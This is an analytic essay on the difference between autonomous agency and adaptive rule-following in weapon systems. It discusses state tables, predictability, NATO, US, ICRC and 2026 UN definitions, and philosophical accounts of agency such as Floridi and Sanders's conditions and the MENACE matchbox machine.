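# Telling autonomous agency from adaptive preprogrammed behaviour in weapons

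## How a weapon can adapt while following a program

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Militaries have used limited versions for decades, mostly guns and interceptors that shoot down incoming rockets and missiles. Newer designs, such as drone swarms, are more flexible. The drones in a swarm adjust their behaviour to one another to carry out a shared task. They can divide up an area, re-plan when one of them drops out and choose targets that nobody specified beforehand, even though their designers may have fixed every rule before launch.

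Observers readily describe such machines as deciding, hunting or cooperating, but people disagree about whether these words for agents fit. Some hold that selecting and attacking targets without a human is all the agency that matters in a weapon. Others think agency comes in degrees, and still others that no weapon in use today has any. The debate draws on a few ideas from robotics and military targeting.

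### States, transition rules and policies

Every such weapon runs on a loop, which the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) calls "sense-think-act". Sensors take in information from the surroundings, software processes it, and the machine acts on the result. Then the sensors take a new reading and the loop starts again. The "think" step is only computation, and may be very simple.

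Memory makes the loop more than a reflex. A system's internal state is whatever it currently stores, such as a position estimate, a task list, or a record of what its sensors detected a second ago. For example, an imaginary gun that guards a gate has three states (search, track and fire). Its sensor can return three readings: no vehicle, a vehicle outside a line that the installer drew across the road, or a vehicle inside that line.

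| Current state | Reading | What the gun does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | No vehicle | Keeps sweeping | Search |
| Search | Vehicle, outside or inside | Turns toward it | Track |
| Track | Vehicle outside | Follows it | Track |
| Track | Vehicle inside | Sounds a warning | Fire |
| Track | No vehicle | Resumes sweeping | Search |
| Fire | Vehicle inside | Fires | Fire |
| Fire | Anything else | Stops firing | Search |

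The last column gives the transition rule, which takes the gun from one state to the next. The third column gives the policy, the complete mapping from what the gun senses and stores to what it does. If *s* is the current state and *o* is the latest reading, the transition rule gives the next state, *s′ = T(s, o)*, and the policy gives the action, *a = π(s, o)*. The Super aEgis II sentry gun is a real counterpart. Wyatt writes in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* that it can operate without human supervision, distinguishes between uniforms and gives warnings before it engages.

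Even this toy example adapts. A vehicle inside the line makes the gun turn if it was searching, sound a warning if it was tracking, and shoot if it had already warned. The gun is only moving down the table, but someone watching from the roadside, who cannot see its state, might say that it had grown suspicious.

The toy can also behave in ways its maker did not foresee. If a lorry breaks down just outside the line, the gun will stay in its tracking state all afternoon, pointed at the lorry, while other traffic passes behind it. That behaviour follows from the third row of the table. The table determines the gun's response to every sequence of readings, but no one could check them all in advance. With one reading each second and three possible values for each, one minute of operation allows about 4 × 10²⁸ sequences.

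Larger systems have the same property. The ICRC points out that testers cannot try all the inputs a robotic system may meet, or even know what percentage of its possible outputs they have covered. Its report distinguishes a narrow sense of "predictable", in which people know the process by which a system works, from a broad sense, in which they know what will result from switching it on. A program made entirely of fixed rules can be predictable in the narrow sense and still be very unpredictable in the broad sense, because what it does also depends on its surroundings.

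Interaction between programs makes this worse. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes, after one automated trade set off high-frequency trading algorithms that acted too fast for people to intervene. None of the algorithms needed a will of its own to produce this result. *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk to diplomats by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), used the crash to warn about autonomous weapons interacting with one another.

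### Supervision, complexity and the origin of the goal

Whether a human is present, how complex the machine's behaviour is and where its goal comes from vary independently, but discussions of autonomous weapons often conflate them.

A human "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it; a human "on the loop" can stop the action but need not approve it; a human "out of the loop" can do neither. The level of supervision has little to do with the machine's complexity. A very sophisticated program may weigh thousands of sensor reports and propose targets, but still need an officer's approval before anything happens. A landmine is about as complex as a toaster, as CNAS told the delegates, yet no one supervises it when it goes off. A machine can also choose its own actions without being aware of anything, as Deep Blue did when it beat the world chess champion in 1997.

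The origin of the goal is harder to see from outside. A self-driving car stops, changes lanes and perhaps picks the route, but the passenger chooses the destination. Armies divide decisions between people in the same way. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes "mission command", a leadership style in which the commander states the intent and the limits and leaves the means to subordinates, on the principle of "what not how". A lieutenant under such orders may improvise a great deal without having chosen the operation's purpose, so wide freedom over means is compatible with a goal that came entirely from someone else. The comparison is limited because a lieutenant could also refuse the order or misuse it for private ends, and whether any machine could do something similar is part of what is in dispute.

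### The targeting steps and four weapons

US military doctrine divides an attack into six steps, often called the kill chain. To *find* is to detect a possible target, to *fix* is to identify and locate it, and to *track* is to follow it as it moves. To *target* is to decide to attack it and with what, to *engage* is to use force, and to *assess* is to judge the effect. Specifying which of these steps a machine carries out describes a weapon better than saying whether it is "autonomous" as a whole.

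For a weapon that does its own targeting, the decision in the fourth step is whether an object matches a target profile. People set this profile in advance as a list of criteria, such as a radar signal or a vehicle shape, and the weapon attacks whatever meets them. A homing missile differs because a person launches it at one particular target, even though it may steer itself over the last kilometres. The person who activates a profile-based weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when.

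The landmine is the simplest case. Its target profile is a weight. It does not search or track, and a single footstep replaces every stage from finding a target to engaging it. The ICRC uses the landmine to illustrate the difference between its two senses of predictability. A mine may go off every time something heavy enough presses on it, but nobody can tell who will set it off.

A close-defence gun or rocket interceptor detects an incoming object by radar, and its software triggers fire within seconds if the object's speed and trajectory fall within set ranges. A crew usually supervises, and the place and the kind of target are known beforehand, so the outcome is easier to foresee than a mine's. However, air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate the systems.

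Some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a drone and a missile, can find and attack radars without a human choosing the target. The munition patrols an area, compares the signals it receives with a stored radar signature, flies to a match and detonates. The explosion destroys it, so others have to assess the result. The munition's software need not be much more sophisticated than the interceptor's. Unlike the interceptor, the munition searches for its target, so its user cannot predict which radar it will strike or whether civilians will be nearby.

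In a searching swarm that carries the same stored signature, the members divide the area among themselves and redivide it when one of them fails. One drone may pick up a signal, another confirm it from a different angle, a third attack and a fourth inspect the damage. An hour later, they may have changed roles. No member performs the whole sequence, and no member's program contains the group's pattern of movement. Such a pattern is called emergent behaviour, and the ICRC expected it to raise particularly serious problems of prediction. Of the four weapons, the swarm looks most like a group of agents, but its profile is as fixed as the landmine's.

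### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Engineers and officials describe such machines as automatic, automated or autonomous, but have no settled way of separating the three. In one common usage, an *automatic* machine repeats prescribed actions whatever happens around it, like a factory robot; an *automated* machine adjusts to feedback from its environment; and an *autonomous* machine combines that feedback with its own analysis of the situation. The ICRC reports this usage but does not rely on it, because there is "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". It adds that the labels change over time. People once considered aircraft autopilots intelligent but now class them as merely automated.

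NATO has tried to distinguish automated from autonomous systems in its 2020 glossary, whose definitions are reproduced in Taddeo and Blanchard's *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An automated system "follows a predetermined set of rules to provide a predictable outcome". An autonomous system decides and acts to accomplish "desired goals, within defined parameters", using acquired knowledge and an evolving picture of its situation. Its course of action may be unpredictable.

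The searching swarm partly fits both of NATO's definitions, because it follows predetermined rules, as an automated system does, but its course of action is unpredictable, as an autonomous system's may be. The definitions distinguish the two kinds of system only if fixed rules produce predictable actions, and the broken-down lorry was enough to make the swarm's actions unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard also object that "desired goals" could mean the organisation's goals or the machine's, an ambiguity that matters more for the question of agency.

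NATO's glossary *AAP-06(2019)* also treats programming as compatible with autonomy, which it defines as the ability to function "within parameters established by programming and without outside intervention". By contrast, a flyer from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, says that a system bound to its given rules is only automated, however broad or complex the rules. The flyer concedes that a car's navigation system is technically autonomous, but says nobody would call it that because most people give the word a philosophical meaning.

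Sources that agree on how a landmine works still label it differently. The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says mines may be regarded as "rudimentary autonomous weapons", while Taddeo and Blanchard, who draw on the theory of software agents, class a mine as automatic because it merely reacts to a trigger. The label a government or manufacturer gives a weapon is therefore poor evidence of what the weapon does, and it is better to ask directly about its states, rules and goal.

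### Training before launch and learning after it

Nobody writes the rules of a machine-learning system one by one. Engineers expose an algorithm to data, and the algorithm builds a model that then governs the system's output. Whether a weapon that uses such a model is still following a program depends on when this training ends.

The guard gun could identify vehicles using a neural network, trained on thousands of photographs and then frozen, instead of a written description. Its makers may be unable to explain why the network classifies a certain hay cart as a vehicle, which makes the gun less predictable in the narrow sense. But the network will classify the same image the same way throughout its service. It is a fixed rule, though a very long one that no human wrote, so a weapon that runs on it is still preprogrammed in the sense that matters here. When the ICRC surveyed civilian systems,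 most finished training before deployment, because combining the two stages increases errors.

With online learning, the gun's network would keep adjusting itself after each encounter instead of staying frozen. The gun might go on sweeping when it sees an image in May but start tracking when it sees the same image in June, so it would no longer be following the policy that the engineers tested. The ICRC gives the example of a chatbot that continued to learn from the public after release and soon produced extremist statements.

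Whether a machine has changed its rules or only its state depends partly on which part of it one calls the rules, so this distinction is a less firm boundary for agency than it seems. Taddeo and Blanchard count the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts, as part of its internal state. On that description, a network that learns in the field is only moving to a new state, and the learning algorithm that moves it is one more transition rule, which its designers fixed before launch.

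Learning does not give a weapon a new goal either. In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error, using a "reward function" from the developer that scores its success. The program may find a high-scoring strategy that surprises the developer, but the developer still chose what to reward.

### What is in dispute, and what depends on it

People who agree about the engineering still disagree on three questions. Does flexible behaviour under fixed criteria, such as the swarm's, amount to agency? What would it add if a weapon set its own goal, adopting or changing the result it pursues without a human supplying it? And could an inspector, or an enemy who sees only the weapon's conduct, tell a weapon that sets its own goal from one that adapts under fixed criteria?

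The answers affect which weapons any new rules would cover. In September 2026 a UN group of governmental experts agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system by its ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator. That wording doesn't depend on whether the weapon learns or where its goal came from, so a weapon that follows fixed rules is not exempt. China's position in 2018 was much narrower, because it listed learning that expands the machine's functions beyond human expectations among the basic characteristics of such weapons. None of the four described above has to do that. Networks raise a further difficulty. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari notes that the parts of a network that spot a target, validate it and strike it may change with circumstances, so no one can necessarily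 say in advance which combination is "the weapon".

None of this is binding law yet. The November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts met, did not open treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to US and Russian opposition. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that its legal status remains unsettled.

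Whether a weapon's rules are fixed also affects how well reviewers can foresee its effects. Before fielding a new weapon, states party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether its use would be lawful, which reviewers can do only if they can predict what it will do. If the rules are fixed, reviewers can at least examine the ones the weapon will follow in use. A weapon that keeps learning, as the UN's disarmament research institute has put it, "is not the same system it was when deployed or verified for deployment".

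Whether a weapon is following a program also affects who can be held responsible for harm. If a radar-hunting swarm destroys an airport's weather radar because its signal resembles the stored signature, investigators can ask who wrote the profile, who chose the area and who ordered the launch. Those people may be hard to identify, and many of them may share the fault, but people did make each of those decisions. If the weapon had instead adopted an aim nobody gave it, investigators could not trace that aim to a person who chose it.

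## The view that selecting and attacking without a human is enough

On the functional view, a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without a human. Nobody needs to settle whether the weapon is an agent or whether anything inside it amounts to a choice, and its software can be a seven-row table or a large neural network. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the "standard" view because the US Defense Department, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and many other states and scholars share it. They quote the scholar Heather Roff, who describes machine autonomy as "merely the ability to act in the world" with nobody immediately directing the action.

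The argument for this view starts with what the person using the weapon knows about the target. A gunner who fires at a tank has chosen that tank and can say why it was a lawful target, whereas someone who activates a weapon with a target profile has only a description of what it will attack. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people who activate such a weapon cannot fully meet this duty, because it concerns the actual person or object attacked. This problem arises whether the weapon uses a pressure plate or a neural network, and establishing whether the network is an agent would not solve it.

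The functional view is also harder for governments to evade than a stricter one, because the test is what the operator did between switching the weapon on and the explosion. Lundgren and Wood complain that Britain once defined autonomy so narrowly that it could deny having or planning any autonomous weapons.

### The US and Red Cross definitions

The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, meaning an operator who watches and can override them. The department reissued the directive in January 2023. Sari still cited that version in the second half of 2026, as did Lundgren and Wood.

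The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at one particular ship is an example. The annotated text published by CNAS (2023) shows that the policy applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and to non-lethal as well as lethal force.

The ICRC's shorter 2026 wording describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention". At the November 2026 review conference, the US favoured voluntary norms, as Jurist reports, while the ICRC called for binding rules. They describe the weapons in nearly the same way despite this disagreement, which is some evidence that the functional definition does not commit its users to a particular view of what the rules should be.

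### Paragraph 25

The UN's group of governmental experts took the same approach. The group met formally for 30 days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. On the night of 4 September 2026, the 128 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on basic elements for defining and using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). Paragraph 25 of the group's report, whose opening sentence Aurel Sari quotes on EJIL: Talk!, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system in four steps.

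The system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together", so a launcher, a radar and a computer in three different places can make up one system.

This combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The US and Red Cross wording does not include identifying. Negotiators had long agreed on these three verbs. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target".

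It must be able to do so "in a way that results in loss of life". The chair's draft of June 2026 did not contain these words, and the transcript of the 31 August meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows that states disagreed about them. South Korea wanted a mention of lethal force or of causing death. Panama opposed restricting the characterisation to killing, because humanitarian law also protects civilians from injury and protects civilian objects. New Zealand warned that the addition could narrow the characterisation too much. It said the addition would also require a statement that "lethal" described what the weapon was capable of, since a particular use might only injure someone or destroy an object.

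Finally, the system must be able to do all this "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The test is what the system can do, so a weapon would still seem to fit the characterisation if a supervisor could step in but did not have to.

Three subparagraphs follow the opening sentence. Subparagraph (a) deals with criteria that humans set in advance. Subparagraph (b) deals with the weapon's effects. Reading (b) together with the opening sentence, in den Bosch took them to mean that any use of a weapon with the stated capability is covered, so a swarm that destroys an empty tank would still count. Turkey's delegate said that subparagraph (c) makes the characterisation descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings.

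Nigeria's delegate praised the draft as functional and technologically neutral. Its opening sentence does leave out learning and where the weapon's goal comes from, though goals come up elsewhere in the report, in a provision on mission parameters.

In den Bosch called paragraph 25 a working characterisation, and it could still change before any instrument is finished. Turkey stated for the record that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the group recommended that the November conference endorse the elements and decide how the work should continue. The conference gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The campaign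 coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, so that majority could not open treaty negotiations by itself.

### "Any tank in this area"

Most weapons that select their own targets use criteria that a person has chosen. If choosing the criteria counted as human selection, paragraph 25 would cover almost no weapons. The first sentence of subparagraph (a) prevents this by keeping a weapon within the characterisation even if humans have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The second sentence makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that humans have determined.

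In den Bosch explained the difference between a specific group and a category or class on the evening of the adoption. He said a specific group is one determined by the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. With a category or class, the system itself determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. The UN transcript of his remarks is machine-made and unofficial, so it is more reliable for his meaning than for his exact words.

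Suppose a commander marks out an area on a map, loads a tank profile into a drone swarm and orders it to attack any tank it finds there. The swarm finds and attacks eleven. The commander chose the category and the area, but the software selected the individual vehicles, and would have selected others if others had been there. On this view, the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon system because it selected and attacked the tanks without a human.

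Now suppose scouts have reported a column of eleven tanks at a crossroads, and the commander sends the same swarm to destroy it. The drones may still work out among themselves which drone attacks which tank, and re-plan when one is lost. But people have determined the group of targets, so the exception applies. Germany's delegate gave fire-and-forget missiles, which need no guidance from their operator after launch, as an example of what the exception would leave out.

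The second case is less clear-cut in practice. If the drones recognise the column only by the tank profile, they may attack a tank from another unit that has just driven up to the same crossroads. The column may also have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Ireland's delegate called the exception a loophole because the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack.

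Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia, following the ICRC, preferred the wording "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate feared that the chair's word order would let a system pick individuals out of a broad category, whereas the alternative made clear that a human had determined each target. The chair kept his word order and tried to address the concern in his explanation, which excludes the case Bangladesh feared, at least if states follow it. But he did not say how long a commander's identification of a group remains valid, which was Ireland's concern.

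### Capability and design purpose

That evening, In den Bosch also recorded the understanding that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that the purpose or primary function a system was designed for does not matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but had not adopted them.

Disregarding design purpose fits the functional view well. If design purpose counted, a manufacturer could describe a swarm as a supervised weapon and its unsupervised mode as a backup for when the radio link fails. Ireland had opposed language about design, which it saw as another loophole.

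But a capability test is hard to combine with the exception for specific groups. The same swarm, running the same software, can be ordered to attack any tank in the area or only the column. If capability is decisive, the swarm is a lethal autonomous weapon system on both missions, because it could always have carried out the first. The exception would then help only weapons that can do nothing except attack a target someone has already picked. If the exception instead covers the second mission, the test depends on how people use the weapon, and the same swarm meets the characterisation under some orders but not others. In den Bosch said only that the two sentences should be read together and consistently. New Zealand wanted the exception read narrowly, without implying that "such systems or uses" escape other safeguards, which leaves both possibilities open.

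Lundgren and Wood think the capability test is also too broad. A system built only to shoot down missiles can kill people when it engages them, since the debris may fall on a town. They would reserve the word "lethal" for systems designed to be lethal. Their example is good, but their remedy goes back to relying on the designer's purpose, which the group had decided against.

### What "select" means

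The US, the ICRC and the UN group all use the word "select", but there is no authoritative account of what it involves. Roff has asked whether it means anything more than "detect". If it doesn't, a landmine also selects its target, because it detects the person who steps on it.

Sari points out that selecting, in ordinary usage, is comparative. It requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart and a decision that prefers some to others. A mine does not select in this sense because it makes no comparison. An interceptor that ranks six incoming rockets and fires at the most dangerous one does select, and so does a swarm that finds eleven tanks but has drones for only eight. The gate gun of the previous section is an awkward case because it distinguishes vehicles on one side of the line from those on the other but does not rank them.

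Sari's own account comes from military doctrine. In NATO's targeting process, staff narrow a large pool of candidate targets by operational, legal and other criteria until they approve some for attack. An autonomous weapon takes over only some late parts of this process, such as matching an object to a profile. Even the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, does not decide that missiles and aircraft are the sort of thing to shoot at, although it searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks the result without operator input.

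"Select" could refer to the whole process, including the human's choice of a category, or only to the machine's discovery of a target in that category. No existing weapon selects its targets entirely without humans in the first sense. Many do in the second, but only because, as Sari objects, the definition leaves out what the humans contributed.

The US directive partly avoids this problem by requiring only that there be no *further* intervention after activation. Paragraph 25 avoids it through the first sentence of subparagraph (a). The ICRC's short formula has no such wording, so readers have to infer that "without human intervention" means from activation onwards.

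Sari suggests that a definition should depend less on connecting words, such as the "and" in "select and engage", and more on how the operator and the system divide the work. That seems right, and it lets defenders of the functional view explain selection without mentioning choice. They can say that a weapon selects its target if its own processing, rather than a person, determines which individual object it attacks. The swarm hunting any tank does this, but the swarm sent against the column mostly doesn't, since all that remains to be determined is which drone goes where. However, the landmine would again qualify. Defenders could exclude it by requiring the weapon to compare candidates, which would still involve only computation. They could not require a *genuine* choice, because they would then need the theory of agency that they set out to do without.

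### Networks with no clear boundary

The functional definition also assumes that one can tell which system selects the target. Earlier drafts of paragraph 25 required the technological components to be "functionally integrated". Sari takes this to mean that a component was part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to operate. For example, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without the data.

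The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. In den Bosch assured delegates that it meant the same thing and only avoided terms they might interpret differently. Sari doubts this. Engineers design a launcher and its missile to fit each other, whereas the components of a military network involved in an attack may change from one attack to the next. The word "capable" also widens the scope. Read literally, it could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon merely because the sensor might someday supply data for an attack by that weapon. States might then have to review the lawfulness of equipment that nobody would normally call a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

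Deciding which components belong to the weapon system is fairly easy for a self-contained swarm, since all the drones are part of it whatever roles they exchange. It becomes harder when the swarm takes a target report from a passing surveillance aircraft that also serves artillery units and a rescue service. Under the functional view, one could still decide for each attack by tracing which components took part in identifying, selecting and engaging the target. It is harder to list the components in advance, which is what a reviewer or a treaty inspector would want.

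### One definition for landmines and swarms

The most common complaint about the functional view is that it covers too much. Lundgren and Wood, who accept much of the view, argue this at length. Under the standard definition, anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines count as autonomous weapons, along with the most sophisticated swarm. They add the "bat bombs" that the US tried to develop in the Second World War, live bats carrying incendiary devices, because a bat selects its own roost. Combat dogs would qualify too, and perhaps human soldiers, if one regards an army as a system made up of smaller systems. So might a chatbot that picks out foreign civilians online and sends them tailored propaganda, if posting a message counts as engaging a target.

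A drafter can exclude animals and soldiers by specifying that the weapon must be a machine. They also object that a weapon which "can" select targets stops being autonomous when it breaks down, but this is easy to fix too, and they concede that it may look like a quibble. The serious problem is that the definition is broad enough to cover both a swarm that roams over a city for hours and a gun that shoots at incoming rockets. The swarm would need a stricter rule than the gun, and that rule might be pointless for the gun.

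Lundgren and Wood keep the functional definition as a base rather than raising the threshold. In their base definition, autonomous weapon systems are machine-based weapon systems that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets after activation "without contemporaneous human input". Anyone writing a rule, a doctrine or a scholarly argument then adds modules covering the features that matter for that purpose. The main modules cover the level of autonomy (including any ability to learn in service), the functions that run without a human, whether the designers meant the weapon to be lethal, and whether it targets people or objects. Others cover movement, swarming, and electronic, cyber and information warfare.

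Four of these modules are enough to distinguish the weapons described in the previous section. The swarm carries the same radar signature as the single munition.

| Weapon | Steps without a human | Target class | Moves to find targets | Swarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | One trigger replaces them all | People or vehicles | No | No |
| Rocket interceptor | Find to engage | Objects | No | No |
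| Radar-hunting munition | Find to engage | Objects | Yes | No |
| Searching swarm | Find to assess | Objects | Yes | Yes |

With a scheme like this, states could ban autonomous weapons that target people, limit the time and area of operation for those that move, and place few limits on interceptors, without first agreeing on which of the four is "really" autonomous. This answers the complaint about breadth fairly well, because a broad definition does little harm if the rules attached to it distinguish between the cases. It would mean more work for negotiators, who took three years to agree on one paragraph and would have to agree on the modules as well.

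The scheme is less helpful on autonomy itself. In Lundgren and Wood's examples of refined definitions, the autonomy module reads "with autonomy of level *n*". They leave the levels to whoever writes the definition, but suggest a sliding scale from purely mechanical devices to full moral agents. A regulator who needs only the other modules can leave *n* blank, but anyone who fills it in has to say what makes one weapon more autonomous than another. The functional definition doesn't help with that, because all four weapons in the table satisfy it equally.

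## The view that agency comes in degrees

Lundgren and Wood leave it to others to define "autonomy of level *n*". One answer comes from computer science, where people have called programs agents for decades. Facal (2026) notes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often describe agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility. If agency in this thin sense comes in degrees, a swarm that follows fixed rules can have some of it, and what matters is how much and what kind.

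### Three conditions

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives the best-known version of this view and sets three conditions for being an agent. *Interactivity* means that the system and its environment can act on each other. *Autonomy* means that the system can change its state without a stimulus. *Adaptability* means that its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state. Suppose the rule is *s′ = T(s, o)*, where *s* is the current state, *o* is a new reading and *s′* is the next state. An autonomous system can move to *s′* when no new reading has arrived, and in an adaptable system experience can replace *T* with a different rule.

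To be an agent, a system has to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A hospital thermostat that reads patients' data and controls a heater is interactive, but it changes only in response to readings, so it is neither autonomous nor adaptable. It would become an agent if it could also regulate its own operating criteria.

None of the conditions involves free will or mental states. Floridi and Sanders call an agent a *moral* agent if its actions can cause good or evil, as a weapon's can, but they distinguish being a moral agent from being responsible for those actions. Floridi still holds a similar view. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, an announcement of a talk by Floridi, describes AI as a "decoupling of successful agency from intelligence".

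Whether a system meets the conditions depends on how one describes it. Floridi and Sanders call each way of describing a system a "level of abstraction", meaning a chosen set of observable features. A mechanic and an insurer, for example, can describe the same car without mentioning any of the same features. A system may therefore count as an agent at one level but not at another.

### The matchbox machine

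Their example is Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. Donald Michie built it from 304 matchboxes in 1961, when computers were scarce, according to the blog post *MENACE* (2015).

Each matchbox stands for a position the machine may face on its turn and contains beads, with a different colour for each legal move. The operator finds the box for the current position, picks a bead at random and plays the corresponding move. After the game, the operator leaves the picked beads out if the machine lost, but returns them to their boxes if it drew or won, adding one more bead of the same colour for each after a draw and three more after a win.

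Suppose a box contains two red, two blue and two green beads, so the chance of playing red is 2/6, or 33%. After a win with red, the box has five red beads out of nine, and the chance rises to 56%. After a loss with red, it has one red bead out of five, and the chance falls to 20%. After enough games with these changes, the machine stops losing.

Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees it respond to its opponent and pick its own moves, but cannot tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a long series of games sees it improve, so at this level Menace meets all three conditions and is an agent. Someone who looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's instructions sees that the beads are part of the machine's state and that the rule for drawing and adjusting them has never changed. At this level Menace is not an agent, because it is not adaptable.

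The same thing can happen with a weapon. A swarm might keep a list of places where it has lost drones and plan later flights around them. A gunner who shot down two drones over a ridge in the morning and saw the rest avoid it in the afternoon would probably say the swarm had learned, but an engineer with access to the code would find two new entries in the list and the same routing rule as at launch.

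Some descriptions are still better than others. Floridi argues in his defence that we can rank levels by how informative they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data. The gunner's description is good enough for guessing where the drones will fly next, but a legal reviewer who can read the code has no reason to ignore it. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, similarly distinguish the user's view from the designer's view. They consider agents that run on a table of rules, like the imaginary gun at the gate. They argue that if the agent cannot modify its table, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent and that the designer bears full responsibility for what it does. The designer keeps strong responsibility even if the agent can rewrite the whole table.

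In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) go further than Floridi and Sanders. They hold that agency emerges from social interactions and can vary with the observer, and that one cannot locate or measure it in an individual at all. That is hard to accept in the ridge case, where the gunner and the engineer disagree because the engineer knows more. The gunner might well drop the word "learned" after seeing the code.

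### From lists of properties to a definition of weapons

In 1995, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings drew up a similar list of four criteria for an agent in a weak sense. Such an agent operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state, responds to changes around it in good time, takes the initiative in pursuing goals, and interacts with other agents or people. They distinguished this from a stronger sense, which adds mental notions such as belief and intention.

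In *Secret Agent Man*, a War on the Rocks essay, the social scientist Adam Elkus applies nearly the same list to weapons. He compares an intelligent agent to a good military subordinate, and thinks the real issue is how much authority to delegate to it. He also warns against inferring too much from behaviour, since robots can do seemingly sophisticated things by combining simple, hard-coded behaviours.

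Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, whose 2003 account Taddeo and Blanchard quote, list four properties of autonomous agents:

- Their behaviour tends towards specific results because of internal constraints or representations, which may come from design, evolution or learning.
- They perceive and interpret their environment, so that what reaches them is information and not merely a physical force.
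- They orient themselves towards the input, selecting which stimuli to take in.
- They have internal states that develop according to principles of their own, and their behaviour depends on these states.

The first property can come from design, so a system that follows fixed rules can have it. A radar-hunting munition fits the list fairly well, because it works towards a result, compares signals with a stored signature and filters out most of them.

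Taddeo and Blanchard draw on this work to rank kinds of agent. An *automatic* agent reacts to a trigger and pursues no goal. An *automated* agent pursues a goal and adjusts its actions to feedback. A *heuristic* agent can also make plans, and an *adapting* agent can refine its behaviour as its environment changes.

Their definition of an autonomous weapon system has an agency part and a weapon part. The agency part requires an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a given goal, in a changing environment and without another agent directly intervening. The agent "may also be endowed with some abilities for changing its own transition rules". The weapon part requires that people deploy the system to exert physical force and that it can identify, select or attack a target without another agent. The definition leaves open whether a human is in, on or out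 of the loop.

Taddeo and Blanchard's definition draws on Floridi and Sanders's but gives different results. Floridi and Sanders require a change of state without a *stimulus*, whereas Taddeo and Blanchard require only a change without another agent's *intervention*. The gun at the gate changes state only when its sensor returns a reading, so it meets the new condition but not the original one. Floridi and Sanders also require adaptability, but Taddeo and Blanchard make it optional and state that rule-based and learning systems both qualify as autonomous.

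The table shows how these criteria apply to the landmine, the interceptor, the munition and the swarm. Its entries are based on the assumption that all four have fixed rules and that the last three keep a clock or a running estimate of positions, which lets them change state between sensor readings.

| Weapon | Interactive | Changes state without a stimulus | Adaptable, judged from outside | Adaptable, judged from the code | Place on the ladder |
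|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, once | No | No | No | Automatic |
| Rocket interceptor | Yes | Yes | No | No | Automated |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes | No | No | Automated, or heuristic if it plans its search |
| Searching swarm | Yes | Yes | It may look so | No | Heuristic |

Judged from the code, none of the four meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for being an agent, because none can change its transition rules. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition includes all of them except the landmine. The swarm is the clearest case of Wooldridge and Jennings's social ability, because its members exchange messages, though this leaves open whether the group is an agent.

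### How little the lower threshold excludes

The agency part of Taddeo and Blanchard's definition excludes very little. Any device with memory changes its internal states. A washing machine fills, washes, rinses and spins without anyone intervening, and some models adjust to the weight of the load. The definition excludes washing machines only because they are not weapons.

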